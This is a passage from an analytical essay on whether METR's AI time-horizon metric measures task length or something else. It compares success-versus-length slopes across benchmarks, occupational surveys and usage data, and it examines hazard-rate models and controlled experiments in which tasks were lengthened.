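The size of the steps is less certain. Equal distances on METR's chart correspond closely to equal gains in Rasch ability, and in the Rasch model an equal gain multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task. But this holds only if all tasks have the same discrimination, which is how steeply the odds of success rise with ability. A gain of one unit of ability multiplies the odds by 2.7 on a task with a discrimination of 1, and by 7.4 on a task with a discrimination of 2. Discrimination may differ between benchmarks, since Liu and colleagues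 found that success fell much more steeply with task length on METR's suite and SWE-bench than on GDPval, a benchmark of office work, and MLE-bench, a set of machine learning competitions.

The choice of a logistic curve also affects the size of the steps. Lewis notes that when Epoch AI combined many benchmarks into a single index of ability, a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted the scores about as well as a logistic curve, with R² values only 0.004 apart. The two curves imply different gaps between the same models, and the data give little basis for choosing between them. Lewis calls even a perfect Rasch scale "the right ruler for the wrong thing", because it would measure how well models answer a set of questions.

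Lewis also suspects that the apparent acceleration in 2024 comes from joining two kinds of test. The short SWAA questions make up roughly the easiest quarter of METR's suite, and scores began to rise faster once models could answer these and began completing HCAST tasks. Lewis argues that HCAST separates models more sharply, because a task with many steps magnifies small differences in reliability. If one model gets 90% of steps right and another 95%, they complete 35% and 60% of ten-step tasks respectively. A steady improvement in ability would then look like an acceleration. Kwa and colleagues found a shorter doubling time without SWAA, which fits this account, but their figure covers only models from 2023 onwards, so it fits a real acceleration equally well.

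Lewis also uses the difference between SWAA and HCAST to explain why Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell by a quarter when Barry changed its failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, but this claim has less support. If the SWAA questions were responsible, removing them should have had a similar effect. METR reports that removing them changed horizons by less than 10%.

There is good evidence that the time horizon on METR's tasks has grown exponentially, but not that ability has. In *All of Megan Kinniment's Comments + Replies*, on LessWrong, METR's Megan Kinniment is more confident that the trend on these tasks is some kind of exponential than in the precise doubling time, and least confident in how far any of this applies to real software work. Even the exponential shape is an uncertain guide to the future, because *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, which also uses item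 response theory, found other shapes that fit the past data equally well.

Forecasts also depend on the shape of the conversion curve beyond METR's longest tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the curve to stay straight past 30 hours. A horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, is about 2.5 doublings beyond that point, so reaching it from there would take ten months at one doubling every four months. If difficulty rises twice as fast per doubling beyond 30 hours and ability keeps improving at the same rate, it would take 20 months. If the curve has another flat stretch there, a single model release could move the horizon past it.

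## Does success fall with length in other kinds of work?

If tasks become harder for AI models simply because they are longer, success should fall as the time humans need increases, at a broadly similar rate in law, medicine and programming. It should also fall among tasks of a single kind. If METR's slope instead comes largely from how its suite combines subjects and formats, other collections of tasks should have different slopes, and some may have almost none.

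Different horizons in two domains don't imply that success falls with task length at different rates. A model may have a two-hour horizon in programming and a two-minute horizon at operating a computer by sight, while its log-odds of success fall by the same amount with each doubling of human time in both. The difference in horizons would then mean only that the model is worse at using a screen. Success can also fall at very different rates in two domains with the same horizon.

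### Horizons in other domains

In July 2025, METR published a follow-up study that applied its method to other domains, including science questions, mathematics contests, computer use, video understanding and Tesla's self-driving software. According to Kwa's January 2026 note for METR, horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. For a model with a two-hour software horizon, that would mean a visual computer use horizon of between one and three minutes.

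Kwa attributes this gap partly to poor perception. Epoch AI described the same weakness in 2025 using OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks. People completed about 73% of the tasks, taking a median of 112 seconds, while the best AI system at the time completed just over 40%. A model that misreads a menu will fail a two-minute task for reasons mostly unrelated to the task's length. Epoch AI expected systems to exceed 85% by the end of that year, so the gap was probably temporary.

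In chess, by contrast, METR's approach would have given programs of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days, according to a calculation by Tamay Besiroglu that Epoch AI cites. The calculation depends on a speculative conversion from chess ratings to human time. Even if it is right, those horizons would not have shown that the programs could do a day's office work.

The human times in METR's cross-domain study are rougher than those for its own tasks. For the contest problems, an early version of the analysis divided the average time people took by the share of people who succeeded, so a 10-minute problem that half of them solved counted as 20 minutes. The adjusted length partly measures how hard a problem is for people, so AI success would probably fall as it increases even if length itself had no effect.

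Growth rates also differed between domains. In the early figures, horizons in mathematics contests had grown about fiftyfold in a year, doubling every two months. Tesla's software had improved sixfold in three years, doubling every 14 months. METR describes the trends in other domains as similarly exponential, but expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

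These results rule out a universal conversion from the time a task takes a human to a model's chance of success. They are much weaker evidence about trends in time horizons, because horizons would grow in every domain if models were improving in every domain, regardless of why the longer tasks were harder.

### Videos and freelance jobs

On the video benchmark, models did about as well on long videos as on short ones. The early analysis used video length as the time a person would need, which is a poor measure. Someone who can skip through an hour-long video or search its transcript may answer a question about it in three to ten minutes. So models may only have done as well on longer videos because questions about them don't take people much longer to answer. Even if there is another reason, a horizon calculated from these results would mean very little.

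The SWE-Lancer result is harder to explain, because it comes from the kind of work in which METR finds a steep slope. The OpenAI benchmark consists of about 1,400 freelance software jobs from Upwork, for which clients had paid more than $1 million in total. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Kwa thinks price should be a decent proxy for engineers' hours, and admits in the METR note to not knowing why it didn't correlate with success.

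Price may be a worse proxy for task length than Kwa supposes. A client may pay more because a job is urgent or because earlier freelancers failed at it, and a cheap job can take days. Such noise would weaken a correlation between success and length, though it would have to be severe to remove a strong one. SWE-Lancer therefore suggests that METR's slope may not apply even to other software work, but without measured human times it can't show that length has no effect.

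### Six thousand occupational tasks

In the largest test so far, an MIT study titled *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to rate AI answers to tasks from their own occupations. They started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each job. They used GPT-4 to pick out the tasks on which a text-only model could save at least 10% of the worker's time, leaving 11,768 of 18,786. They then used GPT-5 to turn each task into self-contained scenarios of about 150 words at most.

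The published results cover 6,648 tasks and 12,078 scenarios. Five models, drawn from 41 released between June 2023 and August 2025, answered each scenario. A worker with at least six months in the occupation then rated all five answers from 1 to 9 by how a manager would view them, without being told that they came from AI. The study counts a rating of 7 or more as a success, meaning that the manager could use the answer without edits.

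The workers also estimated how long each task would take a person. The median estimate was 2.75 hours, and the middle 80% ran from half an hour to 25 hours. One five-minute task is to split a restaurant bill into three checks, with a happy-hour discount and different taxes on food and alcohol. One week-long task is to design a nine-month leadership program for a manufacturing firm.

Models succeeded 60% of the time overall, and success fell only slowly with length. With human time t in minutes, the fitted curve is

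log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 · log₁₀(t)

This gives 70% success on five-minute tasks, 63% on one-hour tasks and 54% on 24-hour tasks. By comparison, GPT-5's curve on METR's suite falls from 66% at one hour to 26% at eight hours.

The paper's title refers to this difference. On a steep curve, a small improvement takes a narrow band of tasks from near-certain failure to near-certain success, like a breaking wave, while on a flat curve it raises success a little at every length, like a tide. Newer models in the survey improved evenly across task lengths, with a slope of −0.27 for frontier models from 2023 and 2024 and −0.28 for those from 2025. Larger models had a steeper slope than smaller ones (−0.32 against −0.23) because their advantage was greatest on short tasks.

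### Checking the units

Mertens and colleagues applied their method to METR's data and got a slope of −1.08, four times as steep as the slope in their own data. The comparison makes sense only if both slopes use the same unit. METR reports its slopes per doubling of human time, and the same slope expressed per tenfold increase is 3.32 times as large.

The slope of −1.08 fits METR's other results only if it is per tenfold increase in task length. METR's average success rate falls by about seven percentage points per doubling, or 23 points per tenfold increase. A logistic curve with a slope of −1.08 per tenfold increase falls by a similar amount, up to 27 points. If −1.08 were per doubling, the slope would be −3.6 per tenfold increase, much steeper than the curve of any typical model in the suite.

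However, the fourfold difference between the pooled slopes understates the difference for individual models. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 50% horizons were four to six times as long as their 80% horizons, which implies slopes between −1.8 and −2.3 per tenfold increase in task length. METR's pooled slope is flatter because the data combine models as unequal as GPT-2 and o3. Mertens and colleagues tested models from a period of only about two years, and most of their single-model curves were no steeper than their pooled one. For individual models, METR's slopes are therefore about seven or eight times as steep as theirs.

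### Slopes by job family

Mertens and colleagues also fitted a separate slope to each of 22 job families. In 11 of them, success clearly fell as tasks took humans longer, with slopes between −0.14 and −0.39 per tenfold increase in human time. In the other 11, the slope was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The table shows eight of the families, with 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

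| Job family | Average human time | Success rate | Slope per tenfold increase | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal care and service | 2.9 hours | 66% | −0.39 | −0.61 to −0.17 |
| Architecture and engineering | 21.3 hours | 55% | −0.34 | −0.50 to −0.18 |
| Computer and mathematical | 20.2 hours | 56% | −0.29 | −0.41 to −0.17 |
| Management | 16.8 hours | 56% | −0.28 | −0.40 to −0.16 |
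| Office and administrative support | 3.2 hours | 64% | −0.14 | −0.28 to 0.00 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 3.8 hours | 65% | −0.06 | −0.20 to 0.08 |
| Legal | 10.1 hours | 50% | 0.07 | −0.32 to 0.46 |
| Farming, fishing and forestry | 4.5 hours | 68% | 0.21 | −0.63 to 1.05 |

A slope indistinguishable from zero may still be negative. Legal tasks received only 600 ratings, and the interval for their slope includes the overall slope of −0.27. The estimate for healthcare practitioners is more informative because it is based on 5,235 ratings. Their slope is close to zero, and its interval excludes −0.27.

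Mertens and colleagues conclude that the relation between length and success doesn't generalize from one kind of work to another. Their table is only weak evidence that the families differ from each other. A standard test of whether the 22 slopes differ by more than chance gives a chi-squared value of about 29 with 21 degrees of freedom, and chance would produce a value that high roughly one time in ten. The evidence that the slopes differ from METR's is much stronger, since none of the 22 intervals comes near METR's slope of −1.08.

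The computer and mathematical family is the most relevant comparison because its subjects are the closest to METR's. Its slope is −0.29, about the same as in management, so the flat curve doesn't come simply from surveying nurses and managers instead of programmers. The tasks themselves, or the ways the two studies measured length and success, must differ.

The survey also provides a real example of the confounding in the invented case with domains A and B. Models do relatively badly on the long tasks of engineers and programmers, but they succeed 68% of the time on the tasks of healthcare support workers, which average 1.3 hours. When Mertens and colleagues compared tasks only within occupations, the slope shrank from −0.24 to −0.17 (both figures adjust for the raters' age, education and similar traits). This suggests that differences between occupations account for about 30% of the slope.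 That may be a slight overestimate, because human times vary less within an occupation, so errors in those times flatten the slope more.

### Could the flat slope be a measurement error?

Mertens and colleagues tested three other explanations for the gap between their slope and METR's.

Near-certain success on the shortest tasks seems to make METR's curve only slightly steeper. METR's suite includes questions that take a few seconds, which have no equivalent in O\*NET, but removing the shortest tasks from the data changed the slope from −1.08 to just −0.99.

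Pooling could also have flattened the survey's curve, since combining models or occupations with different success rates tends to have that effect. But hardly any of the separate fits for each model and job family were much steeper, which is evidence against this explanation.

Errors in the human times are a more serious problem. Workers estimated these times without timing the tasks, and random errors in a predictor flatten the fitted slope. Mertens and colleagues ran a simulation with a true slope of −1.08 and added random errors to the workers' estimates. The slope flattened to −0.27 only when the median error was 5.5-fold, which they consider implausibly large.

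That threshold is too high because the simulation adds errors to the workers' estimates as if they were exact, when errors already account for some of their spread. If the errors are unrelated to the true times, a slope flattens fourfold when about three-quarters of the variance in the logarithm of estimated time is error. Given how widely the estimates vary, that corresponds to a typical error of only about 2.4-fold.

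An error of that size is believable. METR found that 80% of its experts' estimates were within about a factor of four of a task's true length, which implies a typical error of about twofold. Those experts knew the tasks well, while the survey's raters were estimating from a short description.

Errors in human time probably account for some of the gap, and could account for a large part, but there is good reason to doubt that they explain all of it. If three-quarters of the variance were error, the true times of the middle 80% of tasks would span only a sevenfold range, while the estimates span a fiftyfold range. That seems too narrow for a collection that runs from restaurant bills to nine-month training programs. Explaining the larger gap between these results and METR's steeper single-model slopes would require an even narrower range.

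### What the workers rated

Mertens and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the two sets of tasks have different requirements. Most of METR's tasks, such as finding a subtle bug, have a right answer, while many of the survey tasks have a wide range of acceptable answers.

They offer a simple model of why this could matter. Suppose a task of length T contains a number of critical steps proportional to T^γ, and the answer is acceptable only if the AI gets through all of them without a fatal mistake. The exponent γ describes how quickly the steps accumulate as tasks get longer. The number of steps an AI can get through varies from attempt to attempt, and σ measures the spread of that number's logarithm. The slope is then −γ/σ.

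γ would be high for a program, because an early mistake can break everything that follows, and low for a training plan, because one weak paragraph leaves the others as they were. Length causes failure in both cases, but at different rates. However, a flat slope could come from either a low γ or a large σ, which would mean that success depends more on luck or on unmeasured differences between tasks. The survey data aren't enough to determine which explanation is correct.

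Inconsistent rating also flattens the curve. Mertens and colleagues say that rating noise is unlikely to bias their estimates much, which would be true of an ordinary average but not of a logistic slope fitted to pass-or-fail outcomes. Suppose a model's true success rate is 90% on short tasks and 10% on long ones, and raters wrongly fail one in five good answers and wrongly pass one in five bad ones. The measured success rates would be 74% and 26%, and the fall in log-odds would shrink from 4.4 to 2.1.

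The rating procedure may affect the slope. Early in the survey, workers saw the five models' answers in a fixed order, and the slope was −0.36. After Mertens and colleagues randomized the order, it was −0.24. The two waves may have differed in other ways, but both slopes are far from METR's.

Models also had to answer in at most 700 words, even on tasks that would take a person a week. Mertens and colleagues argue that this limit would hurt models most on long tasks, and so make the slope steeper. They add that 84% of answers were under 600 words, so most models weren't reaching the limit.

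The limit could also have the opposite effect, making the success curve too flat if raters miss more mistakes on long tasks. One poor answer to the restaurant task charged $6 instead of $3 for each half of a half-price plate of calamari, an error anyone can check. But a one-page outline of a leadership program can look usable and have faults that might appear only when someone tried to run the program. METR's scoring programs avoid this particular problem.

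The survey's scenarios contain all the information needed to answer them, so they leave out much of what makes long projects hard, such as opening files, using software, or going back to a colleague with questions. Even when a scenario describes a week of work, a model can answer it in one reply. Writing an acceptable plan for a training program, for example, does not show that a model could spend a week developing the program.

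### Success in everyday use

Records of how people use AI provide a third comparison, which falls between METR's agents and the survey's single answers. For its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) analyzed a million conversations on Claude's website and a million requests that businesses sent through its API, all from November 2025. Most used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

On the business requests, success fell from about 60% on tasks that would take a person less than an hour to about 45% on tasks that would take more than five hours. If the tasks in those groups average roughly half an hour and seven hours, the slope is about −0.5 per tenfold increase in task length, which is between the survey's slope and METR's. Success fell to 50% at 3.5 hours, compared with two hours for the same AI model on METR's suite.

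On the website, success fell much more slowly as tasks got longer. If the fitted line continued that far, success would reach 50% only for tasks of about 19 hours. Anthropic suggests this is because people in a conversation break the work into smaller steps and correct mistakes as they go. If so, how steeply success falls with length depends partly on how often a person steps in.

Selection could produce the same pattern, since users decide what to bring to Claude. If they avoid long tasks at which they expect Claude to fail, the long tasks they do bring will be unusually easy. Task length and success rate also vary by subject. Software requests on the website had an average human time of 3.3 hours and a 61% success rate, while requests for help with everyday personal tasks averaged 1.8 hours and 78%. Claude judged whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long a person would have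 needed, so these figures are weaker evidence than METR's or the survey's.

Evidence from other domains makes it very unlikely that success falls with length at the same rate in all kinds of work. The rate isn't even constant within METR's suite, where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises with length between 2 and 30 minutes. But a flat slope in one set of tasks doesn't show that a steep slope in another is an artefact. Success may really fall quickly with length when an agent has to carry out a chain of exact steps, and slowly when a model has to write a page that a manager would accept. METR's slope could still be confounded, but testing this requires evidence about the kind of tasks METR uses.

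### How a flat slope inflates horizons

A flat success curve makes time horizons hard to interpret. In the occupational survey, models succeeded somewhat more than half the time at almost every task length, and the fitted curve reaches 50% at about 100 hours and 80% at less than three seconds. The 50% horizon alone would suggest that the models could handle nearly any office task, and the 80% horizon alone would suggest that they could handle none.

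Growth in the horizon is equally sensitive to the slope. With a slope of −s per tenfold increase in human time, a gain of g in log-odds at every length multiplies the horizon by

10^(g/s)

A gain of 0.3 in log-odds raises success from 60% to 67%. That gain multiplies the horizon by 1.9 (10^0.278) with METR's pooled slope of −1.08, and by about 13 (10^1.11) with the survey's slope of −0.27.

If log-odds rise by d each year, the doubling time in months is

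12 × 0.301 × s / d

where 0.301 is the base-10 logarithm of 2. For frontier models, Mertens and colleagues found a slope of −0.308 and a yearly gain of 0.411, which gives a doubling time of 2.7 months. The next table keeps this yearly gain and changes only the slope.

| Slope per tenfold increase | Growth in horizon from a gain of 0.3 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| −1.88 (GPT-5 on METR's suite) | 1.4 times | 16.5 months |
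| −1.08 (METR's data, pooled) | 1.9 times | 9.5 months |
| −0.308 (survey, frontier models) | 9.4 times | 2.7 months |
| −0.06 (survey, healthcare practitioners) | 100,000 times | 16 days |

Mertens and colleagues point out that a nearly flat curve could produce an extremely short doubling time with almost no increase in what AI can automate. They therefore prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates. On tasks of about an hour and a half, frontier models' success rate rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

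Progress in the survey looks faster than on METR's suite when measured by doubling time, even at the suite's recent pace, but slower when measured by log-odds. The survey's models gained 0.41 in log-odds a year. With a slope like GPT-5's, a doubling every 207 days corresponds to a gain of about 1.0 a year, and a doubling every four months to about 1.7.

The two measures also give conflicting results within the survey. For answers that were merely usable, the horizon doubled every 2.7 months, and the failure rate halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years, depending on task length. For answers better than an average worker's, the horizon doubled every 1.6 months, but the failure rate took 3.2 to 4.5 years to halve. Failures declined most slowly at the highest standard, although doubling times alone would suggest that models were improving fastest there.

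The survey's doubling time may need correcting, depending on why its slope is flat. Inconsistent ratings shrink the slope and the yearly gain by similar proportions, so the doubling time stays about right. Errors in the workers' time estimates shrink only the slope, which makes the doubling time look too short. If these errors explain the whole difference from METR's pooled slope, the true doubling time is about 9.5 months, longer than in METR's long-run trend.

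## Does a task become harder because it is longer?

The slopes so far all come from comparing different tasks. To find the effect of length itself, some researchers have used METR's data to model how failures build up as an AI model works through a task. Others have lengthened a single task in experiments.

### A half-life for AI agents

The simplest model of how failures build up is a constant hazard, which Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied to METR's results. Suppose a model has the same small chance of failing in every minute of work, counted in the minutes a human would need. Its chance of completing a task with human time t is then

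2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon. Ord calls h the model's half-life, because success decays with task length as a radioactive material decays with time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. A model with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's, so being able to do a day's work doesn't mean being able to do two.

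If each task were a chain of subtasks and any failure ended the attempt, the hazard (the chance of failing at each point in the task) would be constant. Longer tasks would then be harder only because they have more subtasks to fail, and METR's success curve would measure the effect of length itself.

The half-life also predicts horizons at other success rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its 80% horizon should be 59 × log(0.8)/log(0.5), or 19 minutes. METR measured 15 minutes, and Ord considered the difference within the margin of error. The predicted 99% horizon is 51 seconds.

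METR's human baseliners fitted the pattern less well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would give them a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but also that the curve might be misleading because it combined people of different ability.

In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant hazard. As Ord explained in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, a new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds one number, k, to the formula:

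2^(−(t/h)^k)

The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls during a task if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and the estimate for humans was 0.37. The next table applies the competing curves to a model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon. The last column uses METR's two measured horizons.

| Human time | Constant hazard | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) | METR's logistic curve |
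|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99% | 94% | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% | 80% |
| 59 minutes | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 19% |

The choice of curve matters most at high success rates. Ord notes that the 99% horizon is one-twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's, and that the data don't show which curve is right.

Taken at face value, a k below 1 means that longer tasks are still harder, but a model that gets through one hour of a task without failing is less likely to fail in the next hour than it was in that one.

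### How a constant hazard can look like a falling one

The points on METR's success curve at 15 minutes and at four hours come from different tasks, but the Weibull fits treat the curve as if it followed one task from start to finish. Ruiqi Zhao of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that pooling tasks of different difficulty can produce a falling hazard even if the hazard doesn't fall in any single task.

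Suppose every task has a constant hazard. At every length, half the tasks are easy for a model, with a half-life of four hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 15 minutes.

| Human time | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks | One constant hazard, starting from 73% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 96% | 50% | 73% | 73% |
| 1 hour | 84% | 6% | 45% | 28% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 0% | 25% | 1% |

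Overall success falls much more slowly than a single constant hazard would predict. The hard tasks cause most of the early failures. The model fails nearly all hard tasks longer than an hour, so further losses come almost entirely from the easy tasks, where the hazard is low. An analyst who saw only the "all tasks" column would conclude that the hazard falls as a task goes on.

Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. When Zhao simulated tasks that had constant hazards but varied in difficulty, a Weibull fit gave a k of 0.53, even lower than the 0.6 that had persuaded Ord.

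The true hazard could even be rising. One of Zhao's figures shows a curve on which the odds of success fall by a factor of 1.74 with each doubling of human time, nearly the same as GPT-5's 1.76 on METR's suite. Tasks with a k of 0.8, 1 or 2 can all produce this curve, given the right spread of difficulty. With a k of 2, a model's chance of success on any one kind of task drops quickly around some length, but that length varies so much between kinds of task that overall success falls slowly. More data of the same type wouldn't help identify k, because the three curves are identical.

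The success curve does set a minimum for k, so comparing the 80% and 50% horizons can show whether the hazard must be rising. If the 80% horizon is more than a quarter of the 50% horizon, only a rising hazard fits. If it is less than a quarter, the hazard could be falling, constant or rising. The threshold comes from a curve on which each doubling of task length halves the odds of success. The odds at 80% success are four times the odds at 50%, so on that curve the 80% horizon is exactly a quarter of the 50% horizon.

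METR's original horizons for GPT-5, 25 and 137 minutes, have a ratio of 0.18, which leaves all three possibilities open. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio of 0.25 is too close to the threshold to be conclusive. The result can also depend on the task suite. In Zhao's own fits, GPT-5 falls on the "only rising" side with METR's original suite and on the undecided side with Time Horizon 1.1.

### Running the same task twice

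METR's repeated runs of each task contain information that the success curve leaves out. If the hazard is constant, a model is as likely to succeed in both of two runs of a task as in one run of a task of the same kind that is twice as long. In the example above, the model succeeds in both runs on 36% of one-hour tasks (the average of 84% squared and 6% squared) and in a single run on 36% of two-hour tasks.

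If the hazard rises during a task, succeeding twice at the task is easier than succeeding once at a task twice as long, because the second half of the longer task is riskier than the first. Two successes are as hard as one success on a task 2^(1/k) times as long. Success rates on repeated runs therefore distinguish the three hazards, even though their success curves are identical. On tasks at the model's 50% horizon, two runs at the same task both succeed 33% of the time if k is 0.8, 36% if it is 1 and 43% if it is 2.

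Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs for its original suite and for Time Horizon 1.1. For GPT-5 on the original suite, 1/k was estimated at 0.27, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.48. This means that succeeding twice at a task was about as hard as succeeding once at a task 1.2 times as long. On Time Horizon 1.1, the figure was 1.4 times. It would be 2 if the hazard were constant and more than 2 if the hazard fell.

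Other strong models gave similar results. Among models with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes, the interval ruled out a constant or falling hazard for all five on the original suite and for nine of ten on the newer one. None of the main versions of the analysis gave statistically clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. The evidence for a rising hazard is less stable, since none of the ten intervals ruled out a constant hazard when Zhao used only the newer suite's tasks whose times came from baseliners.

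The result depends on several assumptions, including that runs of the same task are independent. If a server fault spoils several runs at once, their outcomes will match for reasons unrelated to the task, which makes the hazard appear to rise. Zhao partly addressed this by comparing only runs from different batches. The intervals still ruled out a constant hazard for all five models on the original suite, but on the newer suite they did so for only three of the five models that could be compared this way.

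The distribution of difficulty also has to be the same at every task length, which is doubtful for METR's suite. The opening steps of a long task must be no harder than they would be as a short task on their own, which Zhao calls the prefix assumption.

Zhao also cites an anonymous paper under review, *The declining hazard reported for AI agents is a pooling artefact*, which independently reached a similar conclusion from METR's repeated runs. It made fewer assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks and found values of k above 1. It also showed that if longer tasks are harder from the start, the estimated k can exceed 1 even when the hazard doesn't rise during any task. Suppose every task has a constant hazard, but the hazard per minute is twice as high in tasks that are four times as long. The accumulated risk then grows with the 1.5th power of task length, so an analyst will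 estimate a k of 1.5.

So the repeated runs undermine the claim that hazards fall, but they don't establish that hazards rise. Models may become more likely to fail as they get further into a task, which would be an effect of length. Or METR's longer tasks may consist of work that is harder minute for minute, which could be confounding. Zhao proves that final results alone can't distinguish the two remaining explanations, except in special cases such as when longer tasks have higher success rates.

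### The same steps in a longer task

To separate the two explanations, an experimenter needs tasks of different lengths that begin the same way, and a record of whether the model is still correct at a fixed point. Zhao built such tasks from chains of arithmetic. The model gets a starting number, a list of multipliers and a list of numbers to add, and has to write out every intermediate value. For example, if the starting number is 2, multiplying by 3 and adding 1 gives 7, and then multiplying by 1 and adding 1 gives 8. All values stay between 0 and 9, so no single step is difficult.

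Each 24-step puzzle was the first half of a 48-step puzzle. The model attempted each version eight times, and Zhao compared its accuracy on the 24 steps that the two versions shared. If a long task were only a short task with more work after it, accuracy on those steps would be the same in both.

Three of the four experiments used Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, with its reasoning mode on. The fourth used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on puzzles of 48 and 96 steps, because 24-step puzzles were too easy for it. Each experiment had 100 new puzzles. Zhao set the main tests in advance, although the evidence for this is Zhao's own dated files, not an outside registry.

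| Experiment | Model | Shared steps | Accuracy lost on them in the longer task (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 | 15.5 points (10.7 to 20.1) |
| Replication, same settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 | 14.0 points (9.8 to 18.4) |
| Replication, recommended settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 | 12.8 points (8.3 to 17.6) |
| Breakdown by cause | Qwen3-8B | 24 | 9.5 points (5.1 to 14.1) |
| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | 48 | 31.5 points (26.0 to 36.7) |

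In the pilot, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the puzzle ended there, and in 573 of 800 when it continued to 48. Under the recommended settings, almost all of the drop in accuracy came near the end of those 24 steps. The failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when they were the last steps of the puzzle and 13.4% when they were in the middle.

The prefix assumption therefore fails on this task, and longer versions are harder even on the steps they share with shorter ones. But the 48-step puzzle also has lists of multipliers and addends twice as long as those in the 24-step puzzle. To separate the effect of list length from the effect of the number of steps, Zhao gave the models the long lists but asked only for the first half of the values. This required an extra sentence in the instructions, and Zhao also measured the effect of that sentence.

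| Part of the loss | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Longer lists in the prompt | 11.5 points | 16.9 points |
| Request for more steps | 1.3 points | 11.4 points |
| Extra sentence | −3.3 points | 3.3 points |
| Total | 9.5 points | 31.5 points |

Longer lists account for all of Qwen3-8B's loss, although they added only 144 tokens to the prompt, and for about half of gpt-oss-20b's. Asking for more steps also lowered gpt-oss-20b's score, partly because it gave no usable answer in 69 of its 800 longest runs. Even if all 69 had been correct on the shared steps, its total loss would have been at least 22.8 points.

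In real work, the amount of material in a task could be one way that length causes failure (a mediator) or a separate cause of failure that is correlated with length (a confounder). Long projects usually come with more files and instructions because they contain more work. But a ten-minute repair in a huge code base also involves a lot of material, so a suite's long tasks may have larger inputs than its short ones for reasons unrelated to their length.

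The experiments also show that the hazard can rise within a single run. With a constant hazard, getting all 48 steps right in one run should be as likely as getting the first 24 right in both of two separate runs. In the pilot it was 50 percentage points less likely. This test uses only the 48-step puzzles, so it doesn't need the prefix assumption. The later steps were no harder in themselves, because when Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct 24th value and set the second half as a new puzzle, its failure rate fell to about that of an ordinary 24-step puzzle.

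On these puzzles, success falls far more steeply with length than on METR's suite. The pilot's results imply that Qwen3-8B got all 48 steps right in at most 22% of runs, compared with 87% for 24 steps. The log-odds of success fell by at least 3.2 when the number of steps doubled, compared with 0.565 per doubling in task length for GPT-5 on METR's suite. The models and the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. But pooling tasks of very different difficulty flattens a success curve, as in the example with easy and hard tasks. METR's gentler slope therefore doesn't show that length matters little for any given task.

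The puzzles are artificial, and neither model had to use tools, explore files or decide what to do next. Zhao doesn't claim that the same effect occurs in METR's suite, where nobody knows whether the early work in long tasks is comparable to the work in short ones.

### Why a simple task fails when repeated

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, lengthened an even simpler task to find out why models fail at it. They gave a model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, so later turns differed from the first only in the turns that preceded them.

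Qwen3-32B, answering without reasoning first, was nearly perfect on the first turn. Within 15 turns, its chance of having made no mistakes had fallen below 50%. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, a model would take 69 turns to fall below that level.

Accuracy on individual turns also declined as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers. When they made all the earlier answers correct, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more mistakes they inserted, the lower accuracy at turn 100 fell. They call this effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make new errors when its context contains its own earlier ones. Making the models larger did not remove the effect.

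Length itself can cause failure this way, since a longer task gives the first error more time to occur and to spoil what follows. But reasoning can remove this effect. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected by earlier mistakes, even when every previous answer was wrong. The models in Zhao's experiments also reasoned but still did worse in longer tasks, so reasoning doesn't remove every effect of length.

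The study also shows how small improvements in accuracy can lengthen a horizon. If a model gets each step right with probability p and can't correct mistakes, its 50% horizon in steps is log(0.5)/log(p). Accuracy of 99% gives 69 steps, 99.5% gives 138 and 99.9% gives 693. Each halving of the error rate roughly doubles the horizon, so the horizon can grow exponentially while accuracy on single steps seems to change very little.

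Sinha and colleagues then tested how many additions the leading models of 2025 could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, reaching 80% at these lengths would require GPT-5 to get 99.99% of steps right and Gemini 2.5 Pro 99.81%. A short test would hardly distinguish the two models, even though GPT-5's horizon is 18 times as long.

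Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that doing well on such a task is necessary but not sufficient for long work. Any wrong addition counts as a failure, whereas a programmer can run the tests, notice a mistake and fix it. Such experiments may therefore overstate how quickly success falls with length in work that allows corrections, but they may also understate it because they leave out planning.

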